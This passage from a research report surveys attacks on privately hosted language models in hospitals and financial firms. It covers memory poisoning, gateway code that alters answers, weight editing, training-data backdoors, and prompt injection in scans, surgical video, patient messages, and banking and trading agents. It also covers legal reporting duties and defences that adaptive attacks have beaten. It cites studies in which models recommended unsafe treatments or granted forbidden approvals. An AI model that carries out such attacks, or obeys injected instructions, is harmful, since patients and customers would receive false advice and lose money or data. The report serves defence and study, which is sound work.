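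Some assistants also save facts about a user and add them to later conversations, so one false entry can affect answers for months. An attacker can sometimes create the entry without access to the database. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) showed that instructions in a web page, document or image could make ChatGPT save a false memory, which at the time did not require the user's approval. In one demonstration, the memory made ChatGPT refuse to answer in later conversations. A privately hosted assistant with a similar feature could have the same weakness unless the application controls what the model may save.

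### Gateway code that edits requests and replies

An intruder who controls the gateway can change both the question that reaches the model and the answer that comes back. On LiteLLM, someone with administrator access could do this with a custom guardrail. Its code could change only answers about a certain medicine, or only those sent to one department.

Such code would keep working if the hospital restored the system prompt or installed a new model. Someone could find it by inspecting the gateway's guardrails or program files. The hospital might also detect it by comparing logs, because the inference engine's copy of an answer would differ from the one the doctor received. That works only if both ends keep full copies of the answers and the intruder can't edit them.

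In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack in the user's browser. Their browser extension used a second model to write a flawed version of the code a person had requested from ChatGPT, then substituted it for ChatGPT's code. The second model ran while ChatGPT was writing its answer, to avoid a noticeable delay. Ten of 13 participants missed both weaknesses the extension introduced. The sample is small, but most participants were graduate students with security training, so ordinary users might do no better.

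### Editing the weights

An intruder can also change the model itself. Some editing methods target a single fact. They find a layer that plays a large part in recalling it, then calculate a small change to that layer's weights that makes the model give a different answer. Researchers developed these methods partly to correct outdated facts without retraining the model, but the same methods can insert a false fact just as well.

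The best-known example is PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration in which a security company edited an open-weight model to give the wrong name for the first person on the Moon. The model otherwise behaved normally, and its score on a standard test barely changed. Ryu and colleagues cite PoisonGPT as evidence that attackers could turn an existing model into a malicious one. The demonstration changed one fact in a model that is now old, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliably it would change medical or financial answers in a current model.

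Further training, called fine-tuning, can alter a model's behaviour more broadly. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors, which make a model behave abnormally only when a certain trigger appears in its input. An attacker can create one by tampering with training data. If the hospital fine-tuned a model on its own records, someone who could alter those records might affect the model without access to its files.

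Replacing the weights on a running server requires write access to the files, and the engine normally has to reload them before the change takes effect. The attacker could avoid both steps by publishing an altered model and waiting for the hospital to download it. In either case, repairing the prompts, documents or gateway would not stop the false answers.

### Why tampering is harder to notice than theft

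Theft can go unnoticed too, but it often leaves signs outside the model, such as a large transfer of data, a login from an unfamiliar place or an unexpected bill for the use of a stolen key. A false answer may leave no such signs, because it reaches the same user over the same connection as a true one.

Models also make mistakes and vary their wording even when nobody has interfered with them. Rehberger notes that companies usually respond by displaying a warning that AI output can be wrong. A doctor who spots an error therefore has an innocent explanation for it and may correct it without reporting it.

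Investigators usually have no correct copy to compare a suspicious answer with, because the assistant writes each answer only once, for one question. By contrast, if an intruder changes a patient's allergy in the database, the hospital can check a backup. To test a suspicious answer, investigators would have to run the same question on a clean system with the same prompt, documents and settings. Even then, most of the difference between the two answers could be random unless investigators also controlled how the model chose its words, as Zhao and colleagues did when they searched inference engines for bugs.

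The intruder can make the tampering harder to detect by changing only some answers. Rehberger demonstrated an email whose hidden instructions took effect in Microsoft 365 Copilot only when a particular person opened it. An administrator who tested the same email from another account would have seen nothing wrong.

People don't reliably catch the errors. Ryu and colleagues also changed ChatGPT's custom instructions, which apply to all of a user's conversations. Seven of eight participants then submitted code with both planted weaknesses. Across both experiments, only two of 21 people reported anything unusual, and neither recognised it as an attack. As of June 2025, ChatGPT did not notify users when someone changed their custom instructions, and showed the instructions only on a settings page.

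The model also doesn't reliably warn the user. In Korn's test of the passage that discredited other sources, the standard system gave the correct answer and pointed out the contradiction in at most 7.5% of cases. The true figure is probably about half that, because the model that classified the answers often labeled them as containing a warning when they didn't.

### What integrity checks can and cannot show

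The usual integrity check compares a file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with one recorded earlier. If the weights have changed at all, the checksums will differ. The recorded checksum must be stored where the intruder can't edit it, or the intruder can replace it along with the file.

A match shows only that this file is the same as the approved one. The LENS attack changes the system prompt but not the weights, so checking the weights alone would not detect it. The hospital would also need to check its system prompts, chat templates, gateway code and settings. Even then, checking files on disk can miss malicious code that exists only in a running program's memory.

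A matching checksum also doesn't show that the approved version was safe. Someone may have altered the model before the hospital downloaded it, and the hospital would then have recorded the altered file's checksum. A digital signature helps by showing which release system produced the file, but LiteLLM's own release system signed the malicious version 1.107.0 in October 2026.

An authentic model can still be easy to mislead. Munir and colleagues tested two of IBM's Granite 4.0 models, which IBM releases with cryptographic signatures. The two models wrote insecure code in 84.1% and 92.3% of the attack tasks, about as often as the other models in the study.

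Checksums are less useful for documents and conversations, which change legitimately every day. A checksum can show that a letter hasn't changed since it arrived, but not that its contents are true. A record of who added or changed each item, and when, is more helpful. Investigators can use it to find everything that came from a compromised account, though it won't identify a false letter from a clinic that the hospital trusts.

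The hospital could also ask the assistant a fixed set of questions every day and compare the answers with approved ones. This would probably reveal a crude change to the system prompt, because the system prompt affects every conversation. But it would miss a single edited fact that none of the questions covered, or a backdoor whose trigger they didn't contain.

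## What harm can follow in hospitals and financial firms?

An attack on a privately hosted model usually harms a patient or customer afterwards, when somebody misuses a stolen record or acts on a false answer. In a hospital, several people may see a decision before it affects the patient, but in finance, some AI agents can move money or place trades without anyone's approval.

### From a compromised gateway to a patient

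Suppose an intruder can run code on the hospital's gateway, perhaps because an administrator installed a malicious release. The code copies every prompt, including the passages from patients' records, and sends the copies to the intruder, who then threatens to publish them.

The same code could also change answers. For example, a doctor might ask whether a patient whose kidney function has fallen can stay on the same dose of a medicine. The model might advise halving the dose, but the gateway could change the answer to say the current dose is still suitable.

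Different people could interrupt these attacks:

| Step | Who might stop it | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway copies patients' records | An administrator who inspects its code and settings | The code may exist only in the running program's memory |
| The copies leave the hospital | Network staff who review outgoing connections | The copies may go to a website that the hospital allows |
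| The doctor reads the altered advice | The doctor, by checking a prescribing guide | The doctor is busy and the advice sounds reasonable |
| The doctor renews the prescription | A pharmacist who compares the dose with recent test results | The pharmacist may ask the same assistant |
| A nurse gives the medicine | The nurse, if the dose looks wrong | It is the dose the patient has always had |

The hospital is more likely to prevent harm from a wrong dose than from leaked records, because several trained people handle a prescription before the patient takes the medicine. Once records have leaked, nobody can get them back.

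A doctor, pharmacist and nurse need separate sources of information to catch a false test result. If an intruder used the application's database account to change a patient's kidney result, all three would read the same false figure. The laboratory's own copy might be the only correct one left.

Researchers have tried several ways of making models give false medical information. Their experiments measured the models' output, but none tested whether a clinician would have caught the errors.

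### False medical facts in the model

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues changed about 1.1% of a model's weights to make it give a false medical claim. They tested the method with 1,025 false statements. After one such edit, a model described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar.

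The edited models repeated the planted false fact even when the researchers reworded the prompt, and they built on it in longer answers. Their perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, did not change, so a hospital that checked only this kind of general performance would have seen nothing wrong.

In a further test, Han and colleagues wrote 1,048 false statements linked to questions from the US medical licensing exam and used them to alter a small Llama 3 model. The altered model's answers differed from the original model's 36% of the time. That figure includes any change, so it doesn't measure how often the model gave the answer an attacker would have wanted.

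The attack requires write access to the weights, which an intruder could get by running code under an account that can change the model files. The researchers' study shows what such an intruder could cause, but they did not break into a server. Han and colleagues expect hospitals to run open models on-site for privacy. They also describe groups downloading a model, fine-tuning it and sharing the result, which could spread one altered model to many hospitals.

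Attackers can also plant false facts before a developer trains the model. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues tested this by putting AI-generated misinformation into the Pile, a popular public training dataset. Tangermann reports in *Poison the AI Well* that they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Harmful content in the output rose by 4.8%.

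Standard tests of medical models did not reveal the poisoning, as NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, also reports. The researchers had more success comparing answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the comparison caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of its alarms were correct.

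This attack needs neither code execution nor access to the weights, because the attacker only has to publish the articles where a developer will collect them. A hospital that downloads the finished model gets the false claims with it. The 0.001% figure is weak evidence of what an intruder could do by tampering with the hospital's own fine-tuning data, because that dataset is much smaller and is used at a later stage.

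### Hidden instructions in scans and surgical video

Some models interpret images as well as text, so an attacker can hide instructions in a scan. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, using images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. The images included CT and MRI scans, photographs of skin and slides of tissue. The researchers asked four models to describe the images, and added instructions to report that the organ looked healthy. They put the instructions in the text prompt, in the image itself or in the image before it.

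The 594 attacks made every model miss more cancers:

| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some instructions were in tiny or very faint type that a person would probably overlook. These worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text worked less well on the two Claude models.

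An attacker would not need to run code to add the instruction to a scan. Hospitals often receive scans from outside radiologists on a disc or through a server, and somebody could alter an image before it arrives. An intruder who could run code on the hospital's imaging server, however, could add the instruction to every scan.

Even without an attack, the best of these models missed about one cancer in six, so none was ready for unsupervised use. All of them were commercial. The leading open-weight model at the time could not read images, so the study doesn't show how well a privately hosted model would have performed.

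A later study, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), tested the open-weight model Qwen 2.5-VL and three other models on 100 short video clips, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or surgical gauze. Qwen's accuracy fell from 70% without an attack to 16% when false text appeared throughout each clip. The accuracy of the most resistant model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 80% to 50%.

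The false text could make a model miss bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. On ten clips that showed bleeding, a label stating that there was none reduced Qwen's accuracy from 100% to 42%. On ten clips without bleeding, a label stating that there was bleeding reduced it from 70% to 3%. These percentages are rough because there were so few clips, but the drops are large.

Zhang and colleagues think an attacker would most likely tamper with the connection between the camera equipment and the inference engine, for example by running code on a machine along that route. They added text to recorded clips and did not attack a working system, so they too show what an intruder with that access could cause.

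A surgeon can usually see serious bleeding directly, which is a stronger check than a doctor has on a written summary. An attack may be more dangerous where staff rely on the software to notice something they can't easily see. Zhang and colleagues mention software that counts surgical items, where an attack could lead a team to leave one inside the patient.

### Altered messages about treatment

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) report the medical experiment closest to a compromised gateway in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient asks a model about treatment, and ran each one three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without an attack, for a total of 216 conversations. In the attacked conversations, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's message before the model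 received it. Some instructions drew on details of the patient's case, and others cited invented studies or guidelines.

The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of the 108 conversations without an attack. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the bad advice persisted when the patient asked follow-up questions. The treatments varied widely in danger, from red ginseng for diabetes to, for a pregnant patient, thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

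The study reports a 91.7% success rate for its most dangerous scenarios, but the correct figure is probably 93.3%. The number of conversations reported for that group matches the group below it in the list of scenarios, so the study seems to have swapped the two labels. This makes little difference to the conclusion.

Larger models did not do much better. Lee and colleagues simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that added hidden text to the first message. They tested the thalidomide scenario five times each on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models recommended thalidomide in 14 of the 15 attacked conversations and in none of the 15 conversations without the attack.

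A real attacker would need a way to change messages after the user has written them, such as a malicious browser extension, cross-site scripting on the chat page, or code running on the gateway. The study simulated this access without breaking into any system.

The 94.4% figure is an underestimate for an intruder on the gateway, who could replace the answer without needing the model to comply. It is more useful for judging attackers who can only add text. The figure also concerns patients using a chatbot on their own. The hospital's doctors would almost certainly reject thalidomide for a pregnant patient, but they might accept a smaller error, such as a dose that is slightly too high.

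### Financial assistants with account access

There is less evidence on finance than on medicine. Researchers have tested trading agents in some detail, but few have attacked the kinds of systems that banks use to serve customers, assess loans or detect fraud.

The broadest test, *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), simulated 31 financial workflows, each with a database that an AI agent could change and rules about what it was allowed to do. The workflows contained 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations. The researchers tried eight attack techniques on each weakness, including false claims of authority and requests to play a role. They judged the attacks by what the agent did, such as granting an approval that the rules forbade, as well as by what it wrote.

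The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, for the weakest and strongest models overall and for three with open weights:

| Model | Payments | Credit and lending | Compliance and money laundering | All 31 workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 41.1% | 41.3% | 52.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (open) | 41.1% | 23.9% | 36.5% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 17.9% | 15.2% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
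| GLM-4.7 (open) | 8.9% | 9.2% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.9% | 2.7% | 11.5% | 6.7% |

The last column is the most reliable because the others depend on how the researchers grouped the workflows, and some of their choices are odd. For example, their detailed list puts insurance claim reviews under credit and international transfer reviews under securities.

An attacker can also try more than once. At least one of the eight techniques worked on 86% of the weaknesses for the weakest model, and on 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant.

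These attacks use only the text of a request and don't require code execution, so a bank customer could try them in a chat window. An intruder who could run code on the application server could call the payment tool with the application's own permissions, without manipulating the model.

Instructions may also come from someone other than the customer. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) describes an attack on a banking agent. The attacker poses as the account holder in a message that addresses the model by name and gives the agent another task to do first. At a real bank, an attacker might put such a message in an invoice or the reference line of a payment.

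If the bank shows the recipient and amount on a separate screen before sending money, the customer can refuse a payment they didn't ask for. This works only if those details come directly from the payment system, not the assistant. It also doesn't prevent leaks of account data, which can happen without a payment.

### Trading

False information could move markets long before language models existed. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

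*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites this case and tests whether invented news could similarly mislead a trading agent. The agent used GPT-4o mini to decide whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 US stocks. Over about 10,000 decisions, invented news succeeded 62% of the time. Conventional prompt injection, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, succeeded 14% of the time. Wang and Saxena argue that invented news works better because the agent's job is to act on news, so a false report doesn't conflict with its instructions.

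Two invented reports of about 30 words each worked on all 15 stocks. Their success depended on signs of credibility, such as a named source or the word "BREAKING". Removing one of these could cut the success rate from 100% to zero, even though the claim stayed the same. A larger model helped against some kinds of false information but not against invented facts, which still succeeded 93% of the time with GPT-4o.

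An attack counted as successful if it changed the agent's action or the number of shares. That includes some small changes, so the 62% success rate probably overstates how often an attack would cause a serious loss. But the sums could be large relative to the account, since each false report led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in the attacker's chosen direction.

An attacker who can't run code can still mislead a trading agent by publishing a false report that the agent's news feed picks up. Many agents may read the same feed, so one report could cause many accounts to make the same trade at once. An intruder inside a firm could put a false report directly into the firm's own feed.

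Brokers including Robinhood and Interactive Brokers now let customers connect AI agents that trade for them. Wang and Saxena report that US lawmakers have begun asking the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, how it will supervise this risk.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) examined what an intruder could do inside the trading system. The researchers gave two kinds of agent $5,000 each and replayed one month of US share prices. One kind chose its own tools and actions, while the other followed fixed stages of analysis, decision and trading. The researchers then altered the record of holdings that each agent read, without changing its real holdings.

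The fixed-stage agent kept seeing shares it had already sold, so it sold them repeatedly. The system allowed short selling, the sale of borrowed shares, which loses money if the price rises. Prices rose, and the agent lost about 61% of its money. Without the attack, it gained 0.9%.

The other agent did not see the shares it had already bought, so it kept buying more. It gained 9.8% over the month, compared with 7.8% without the attack. The higher gain was luck, because the tampering had made the agent take larger risks in a rising market. A firm that looked only at profit would not have noticed the attack.

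Altering the agents' instructions also reduced their returns. The agent that chose its own actions gained 0.9% instead of 7.8%, and made 391 trades instead of 47.

These attacks need access to the operator's system, and altering what the agent reads about its holdings would usually require running code there. The results show what harm an intruder could cause, but losses in real trading may be of a different size. The test covered a single month and ignored trading fees. The losing agent also built up positions worth several times its money, which a real broker's limits would probably have prevented.

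Some trading systems use several agents, one of which acts as a risk manager. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) describes an attack in which an attacker adds text to that agent's input, instructing it to suspend the risk limits. Wang and Saxena report that the study found no arrangement of agents to be inherently robust. A human risk manager would be a better check if they received the actual positions from the broker, because the agents could misreport them.

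### Lending and fraud screening

Much less is known about what happens when someone attacks a model that helps assess borrowers. The credit workflows in *FinVault* provide some direct evidence, but there is little else. Han and colleagues think their method of editing weights could also work in finance, but they tested it only on medical facts.

If a model summarises an applicant's bank statements for a loan officer, an intruder could make it leave out a large debt, and the bank might then make a loan that the applicant can't repay. The intruder could also make the model invent a debt, which could lead the bank to turn down a reliable borrower. The loan officer could catch either error by reading the original statements, but the summary is meant to save that time.

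*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, says prompt injection can target systems that summarize reports, read customers' identity documents or route trading orders. It describes an automated attack that succeeded about 72% of the time on commercial agents, and says the attack transfers directly to summaries and identity checks because the attacker doesn't need to know how the system works internally. That is a good reason to expect the attack to work there, but it is not evidence from a test on a bank's system.

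Fraud and money-laundering checks have an added difficulty because the people under investigation supply some of what the model reads, which can include payment references, identity documents and explanations of where money came from. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), which proposes a system for sorting money-laundering alerts, lists prompt injection through untrusted documents among the system's risks. A successful attack could make the model clear a suspicious payment. An intruder who controlled the software could also have it flag innocent customers, whose accounts the bank might then freeze.

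*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. Most included no tests against deliberate attacks, and the review found little on fraud at traditional banks, such as stolen cards and hijacked accounts. Gabani points out that firms find it hard to publish such work without helping criminals, so banks may have run tests they haven't published.

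Customers are likely to complain if a bank wrongly freezes their account. A wrongly cleared payment is harder to notice, because investigators usually spend their time on cases the system flags. To find such errors, they would also need to review a sample of the payments it cleared.

### Duties after a leak

A leak of personal data from a privately hosted model triggers the same legal duties as a leak from any other system. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals to notify affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach, unless they can show a low probability that the information was compromised. They must also tell the federal government and, if the breach affects more than 500 people in one state, the news media.

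In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both hospitals and financial firms. They must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, they must also tell the people affected.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, also requires EU financial firms to report major computer incidents to their supervisor, even if no personal data leaked. The first report is due within four hours of the firm classifying the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after the firm became aware of it.

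### How far the law reaches altered answers

These rules cover stolen data better than false answers. HIPAA defines a breach as the unauthorised acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health information. In the example of the altered dose, the intruder's code reads patients' data as it passes through the gateway, so the hospital would probably have to notify those patients. It would have to do so because someone saw their records, and the notice might not mention that their doctors had received false advice. If the intruder had edited a fact in the model's weights without seeing any patient's data, there might be no breach to report. HIPAA also requires hospitals to protect health information from improper alteration, but that doesn't by itself require them to notify patients.

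The GDPR goes further, because its definition of a breach includes the unauthorised alteration of personal data. Changing a patient's kidney result would clearly count, and a false statement about a patient that the assistant saved in their notes very likely would too. A model that gave every doctor the wrong maximum dose for a medicine would be dangerous, but that dose is not personal data. It is less clear whether a false answer about a named patient would count if it appeared on a screen but was never saved.

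DORA is broader still, covering incidents that damage the integrity or authenticity of data, or the services a firm provides, so a tampered credit model or trading agent could qualify. But firms must report only major incidents, and a few altered answers would probably fall below that threshold.

The EU's AI Act addresses tampering most directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also mentions the poisoning of training data and of ready-made models. Lee and colleagues overlook this article when they write that European rules lack requirements for this kind of robustness. However, the article does not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December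 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Many of the systems in this section may fall outside the rule. The Act lists systems that assess whether individuals are creditworthy as high-risk, but it makes an exception for fraud detection and does not list trading. Yang and colleagues' description of the Act as treating financial AI as high-risk is therefore too broad. The hospital's assistant might count as high-risk if it is meant to guide treatment, because it could then be a medical device, but it might not if it only finds and summarises records.

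Article 15 is also a rule about how to build a system, so it doesn't cover whom a hospital must notify after an attack. The Act's separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems follows the same postponed timetable. For now, a hospital whose assistant gave false advice without exposing or altering any personal data may have no duty under these four laws to tell the patients. Medical device rules or doctors' professional duties might still require it, especially if the advice harmed someone.

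## Which defences work, and what do they leave open?

The most dependable defences limit what the model's tools can do, so they work even when nobody recognises the attack. If the hospital's calculation tool can't run Python, a referral letter can't make it do so, even if the model follows the letter's instructions. Defences that judge whether text looks malicious are weaker, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until it passes.

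### Removing the sink or the access

Some defences take away something an attack needs, such as an interpreter, an open port or a permission. Each leaves other routes open:

| Defence | An attack it stops | An attack it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No pickle on network connections | A stranger's message makes the inference engine run a command | A message exploits a memory error in the engine |
| Safe file formats, such as safetensors | Hostile weights run code while loading | Python files that come with the model run code |
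| A login that is on by default | A stranger uses an open gateway or inference engine | Someone bypasses the login or steals a password |
| Internal ports closed to other machines | A receptionist's infected computer sends commands to the engine | An attacker uses the chat page, which staff must be able to reach |
| Accounts with few permissions | A query written by the model deletes records | A query misuses records that the account may read |
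| A sandbox for code the model writes | Malicious Python reads passwords on the server | The code gives the doctor a false result |
| Restricted outgoing connections | Malware sends stolen keys to an unknown address | Malware uses a permitted website |
| Signed models and packages | Somebody replaces a file after its release | An attacker takes over the release system and signs a hostile file |

Few researchers have measured how much these defences reduce break-ins, so the argument for them is based mostly on how the attacks work. For example, a program that never loads a pickle can't run code hidden in one, whereas SGLang's denylist was incomplete and let malicious pickles through.

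Some direct evidence supports having logins on by default. When volunteers installed six products for Liu and colleagues, only the two inference engines accepted prompts from strangers, which probably reflects the products' default settings. Liu and colleagues recommend that software require a password during setup, generate a different one for each installation, and warn the operator when outsiders can reach it.

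Operators who followed vLLM's advice on closing internal ports could still leave one open to other machines. The hospital could check for this by trying to connect to these ports from an ordinary office computer.

A gateway needs extra protection because it holds so many keys. Microsoft advises giving each team its own key with a spending limit. It also advises keeping the model providers' keys in a secrets manager instead of the gateway's environment variables, where the intruder in its LiteLLM case found them. Moving the keys makes them harder to steal, but the gateway still has to fetch them to use them, so code running inside it may be able to fetch them too.

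A sandbox runs code where it can reach only what it needs. To analyse test results, the hospital could use a temporary container that holds one patient's results and has no passwords or network connection. Restricting the Python language itself is a weaker defence, and the LLMSmith paper reports getting past such restrictions in two applications. A container is also a poor sandbox if it can control other containers, as Kestra could in one of Microsoft's cases.

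Microsoft recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those to a short list of named services, and refusing direct connections to numeric internet addresses. The LiteLLM intruder's code used such addresses. It also sent signals through DNS lookups, the requests that turn website names into addresses, so operators need to filter and log those too. An intruder may still be able to collect data without an outgoing connection. In the Kestra case, the attacker saved some data in Kestra's own storage, where someone with access to Kestra could have read it later.

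Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that the rules should also cover internal destinations. In their TicketOracle tests, the server sent the harmful requests to itself, so they would not have passed through a firewall at the edge of the network. They advise requiring a login on administrative pages even when only the local machine can reach them.

These measures also limit the damage from prompt injection. In the post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C suggests treating the model as a confusable deputy. On that view, the hospital should give the assistant only permissions that would be safe even if the model followed instructions in a malicious letter.

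### Judging text when the attacker adapts

Developers often test prompt-injection defences with a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker can try something, see what happens and change the wording. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, automated this process and used it on 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally reported success rates near zero. The table shows six of the defences against prompt injection:

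| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers show the model which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | The prompt repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | A separate model labels text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model labels text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
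| MELON | The model runs a second time without the user's request | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

MELON runs the model a second time, with only the task of summarising what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool calls as in the first run, MELON attributes them to instructions hidden in that material. An attacker got past this check by adding a condition that made the model ignore the hidden instructions whenever its task was to summarise.

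These attackers had advantages that many real ones lack. Nasr and colleagues gave them plenty of computing power and, in the attack on the detectors, access to each detector's confidence score. An outside clinic that plants text in a referral letter may get only one attempt and no feedback. But if the hospital uses an open-weight model and a public detector, the attacker can download both and practise on them.

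Weaker adaptive attacks still do better than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used attackers that saw only the outcome of each attempt. On a small open-weight Qwen model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the strongest adaptive attack. The gap was smaller on a Llama model, at 11.5 percentage points.

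A short test can also make a defence look safer than it is. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a system prompt and had an AI attacker try to extract them, with ten attempts per round. An input check that combined fixed patterns with a second model failed in round 39. Rules telling the model never to reveal credentials failed in round 49. Placing the security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted longest, until round 277. In every case the attacker learned very little for many rounds and then got most or all of the secrets at once.

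A filter written in ordinary code did better. It blocked any answer containing part of the system prompt, and the researchers detected no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The test design partly explains that result, because the researchers also identified leaks by searching for exact text. If the model had reversed or encoded a secret, both the filter and the scoring could have missed it. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences. Their simplest recommendation, to keep secrets out of prompts where possible, doesn't depend on the filter.

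Shi and colleagues found that only 7% of 1,856 tool descriptions, which tell a model what each tool does, contained any security guidance. Their system rewrites the descriptions to add safety guidance and has the model review each tool call before running it. In a test with 792 malicious prompts, only 0.13% of attacks succeeded. The result is promising, but the defence still depends on the model's judgement, and other defences with similarly low attack success rates later failed against stronger attacks.

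Detectors are still worth having as an extra layer. Nasr and colleagues note that they are fairly easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. But they may not cover every danger. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reviewed the checks in Guardrails AI, a framework for screening a model's inputs and outputs, and found that few applied directly to the attacks they studied. One exception was a check on SQL.

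### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, doesn't try to detect malicious text. It keeps outside text from choosing what the system does. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the parts of the design, which uses two models and an interpreter. Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's assistant to list the medicines in a referral letter and file the list as a draft note:

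1. A planning model, which sees the doctor's request but not the letter, writes a short program. The program fetches the letter, extracts the medicines and files the note.
2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the letter, the interpreter gives the letter to a second model that has no tools. This model returns a list of medicines.
4. The interpreter labels the list with its source and with who may read it, then checks the label before passing the list to the filing tool.

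If the letter contains an instruction to fetch other patients' records, the second model may be misled by it but cannot act on it. The planning model never receives the instruction, and the program contains no step for fetching those records.

The letter can still make the second model return a false list of medicines, which the assistant would then file. The labels let the hospital set rules about untrusted data, such as never sending records to an address that came from a letter, but they can't show whether the medicines listed are correct.

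The letter's author may also influence which part of the plan runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering. If the doctor asked the assistant to alert a pharmacist whenever a letter mentions a certain medicine, the author could trigger or prevent the alert, but could not add a new step to the plan.

This protection can make an assistant much less useful. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, compared published defences on AgentDyn, a set of tasks in which an agent may need to follow instructions from outside material. The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model:

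| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 61% | 32% |
| Repeating the user's request | 70% | 67% | 17% |
| Spotlighting | 68% | 62% | 28% |
| Limiting which tools are available | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| AgentWatcher | 45% | 12% | 0.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The researchers' own defence | 65% | 63% | 0.9% |

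CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the 60 ordinary tasks, and the result was the same with GPT-4o mini. These tasks suit it badly because its planning model has to write the program before the outside instructions are read. For example, at the hospital it would have trouble with a request to arrange whatever tests a letter recommends. It completed 13 of 28 cases in a separate part of the benchmark, though.

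The comparison may be unfair to some of the defences, because researchers with a competing method set them up. With Progent, which restricts an agent's permissions, 91% of attacks on the Qwen model succeeded, compared with 32% with no defence. On GPT-4o mini, fewer attacks succeeded with Progent than without it. This suggests a problem with how Progent worked in this set-up, so a team considering any of these defences should test it on its own tasks.

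The researchers' own defence came from an AI system that repeatedly rewrote the software around the model and kept versions that were safer without becoming much less useful. Its 0.9% result was measured against fixed attacks. The team then developed new attacks against versions of this defence and collected 82 that worked on the version they targeted without disrupting the user's task. Of those, 43 also achieved the attacker's goal on all four versions chosen for a further test.

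Separation can also increase token use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied such designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A version based on CaMeL added 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used, and one based on Fides, a similar design, added 29.6 times as many because it called the planning model again at every step. Fake cookie notices and altered pixels could still mislead the agents.

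In the hospital, separation best suits fixed jobs such as extracting a list from a letter. Doctors who want an assistant that can follow whatever a document says would have to rely more on narrow permissions and on approving important actions themselves.

### Repairing flaws with AI

Developers still have to repair flaws in the application, and they increasingly use AI for this. Ma and colleagues tested whether AI can repair flaws that attackers exploit through a model's actions. They tried all 20 combinations of five repair programs and four models on in-the-loop flaws and ecosystem flaws.

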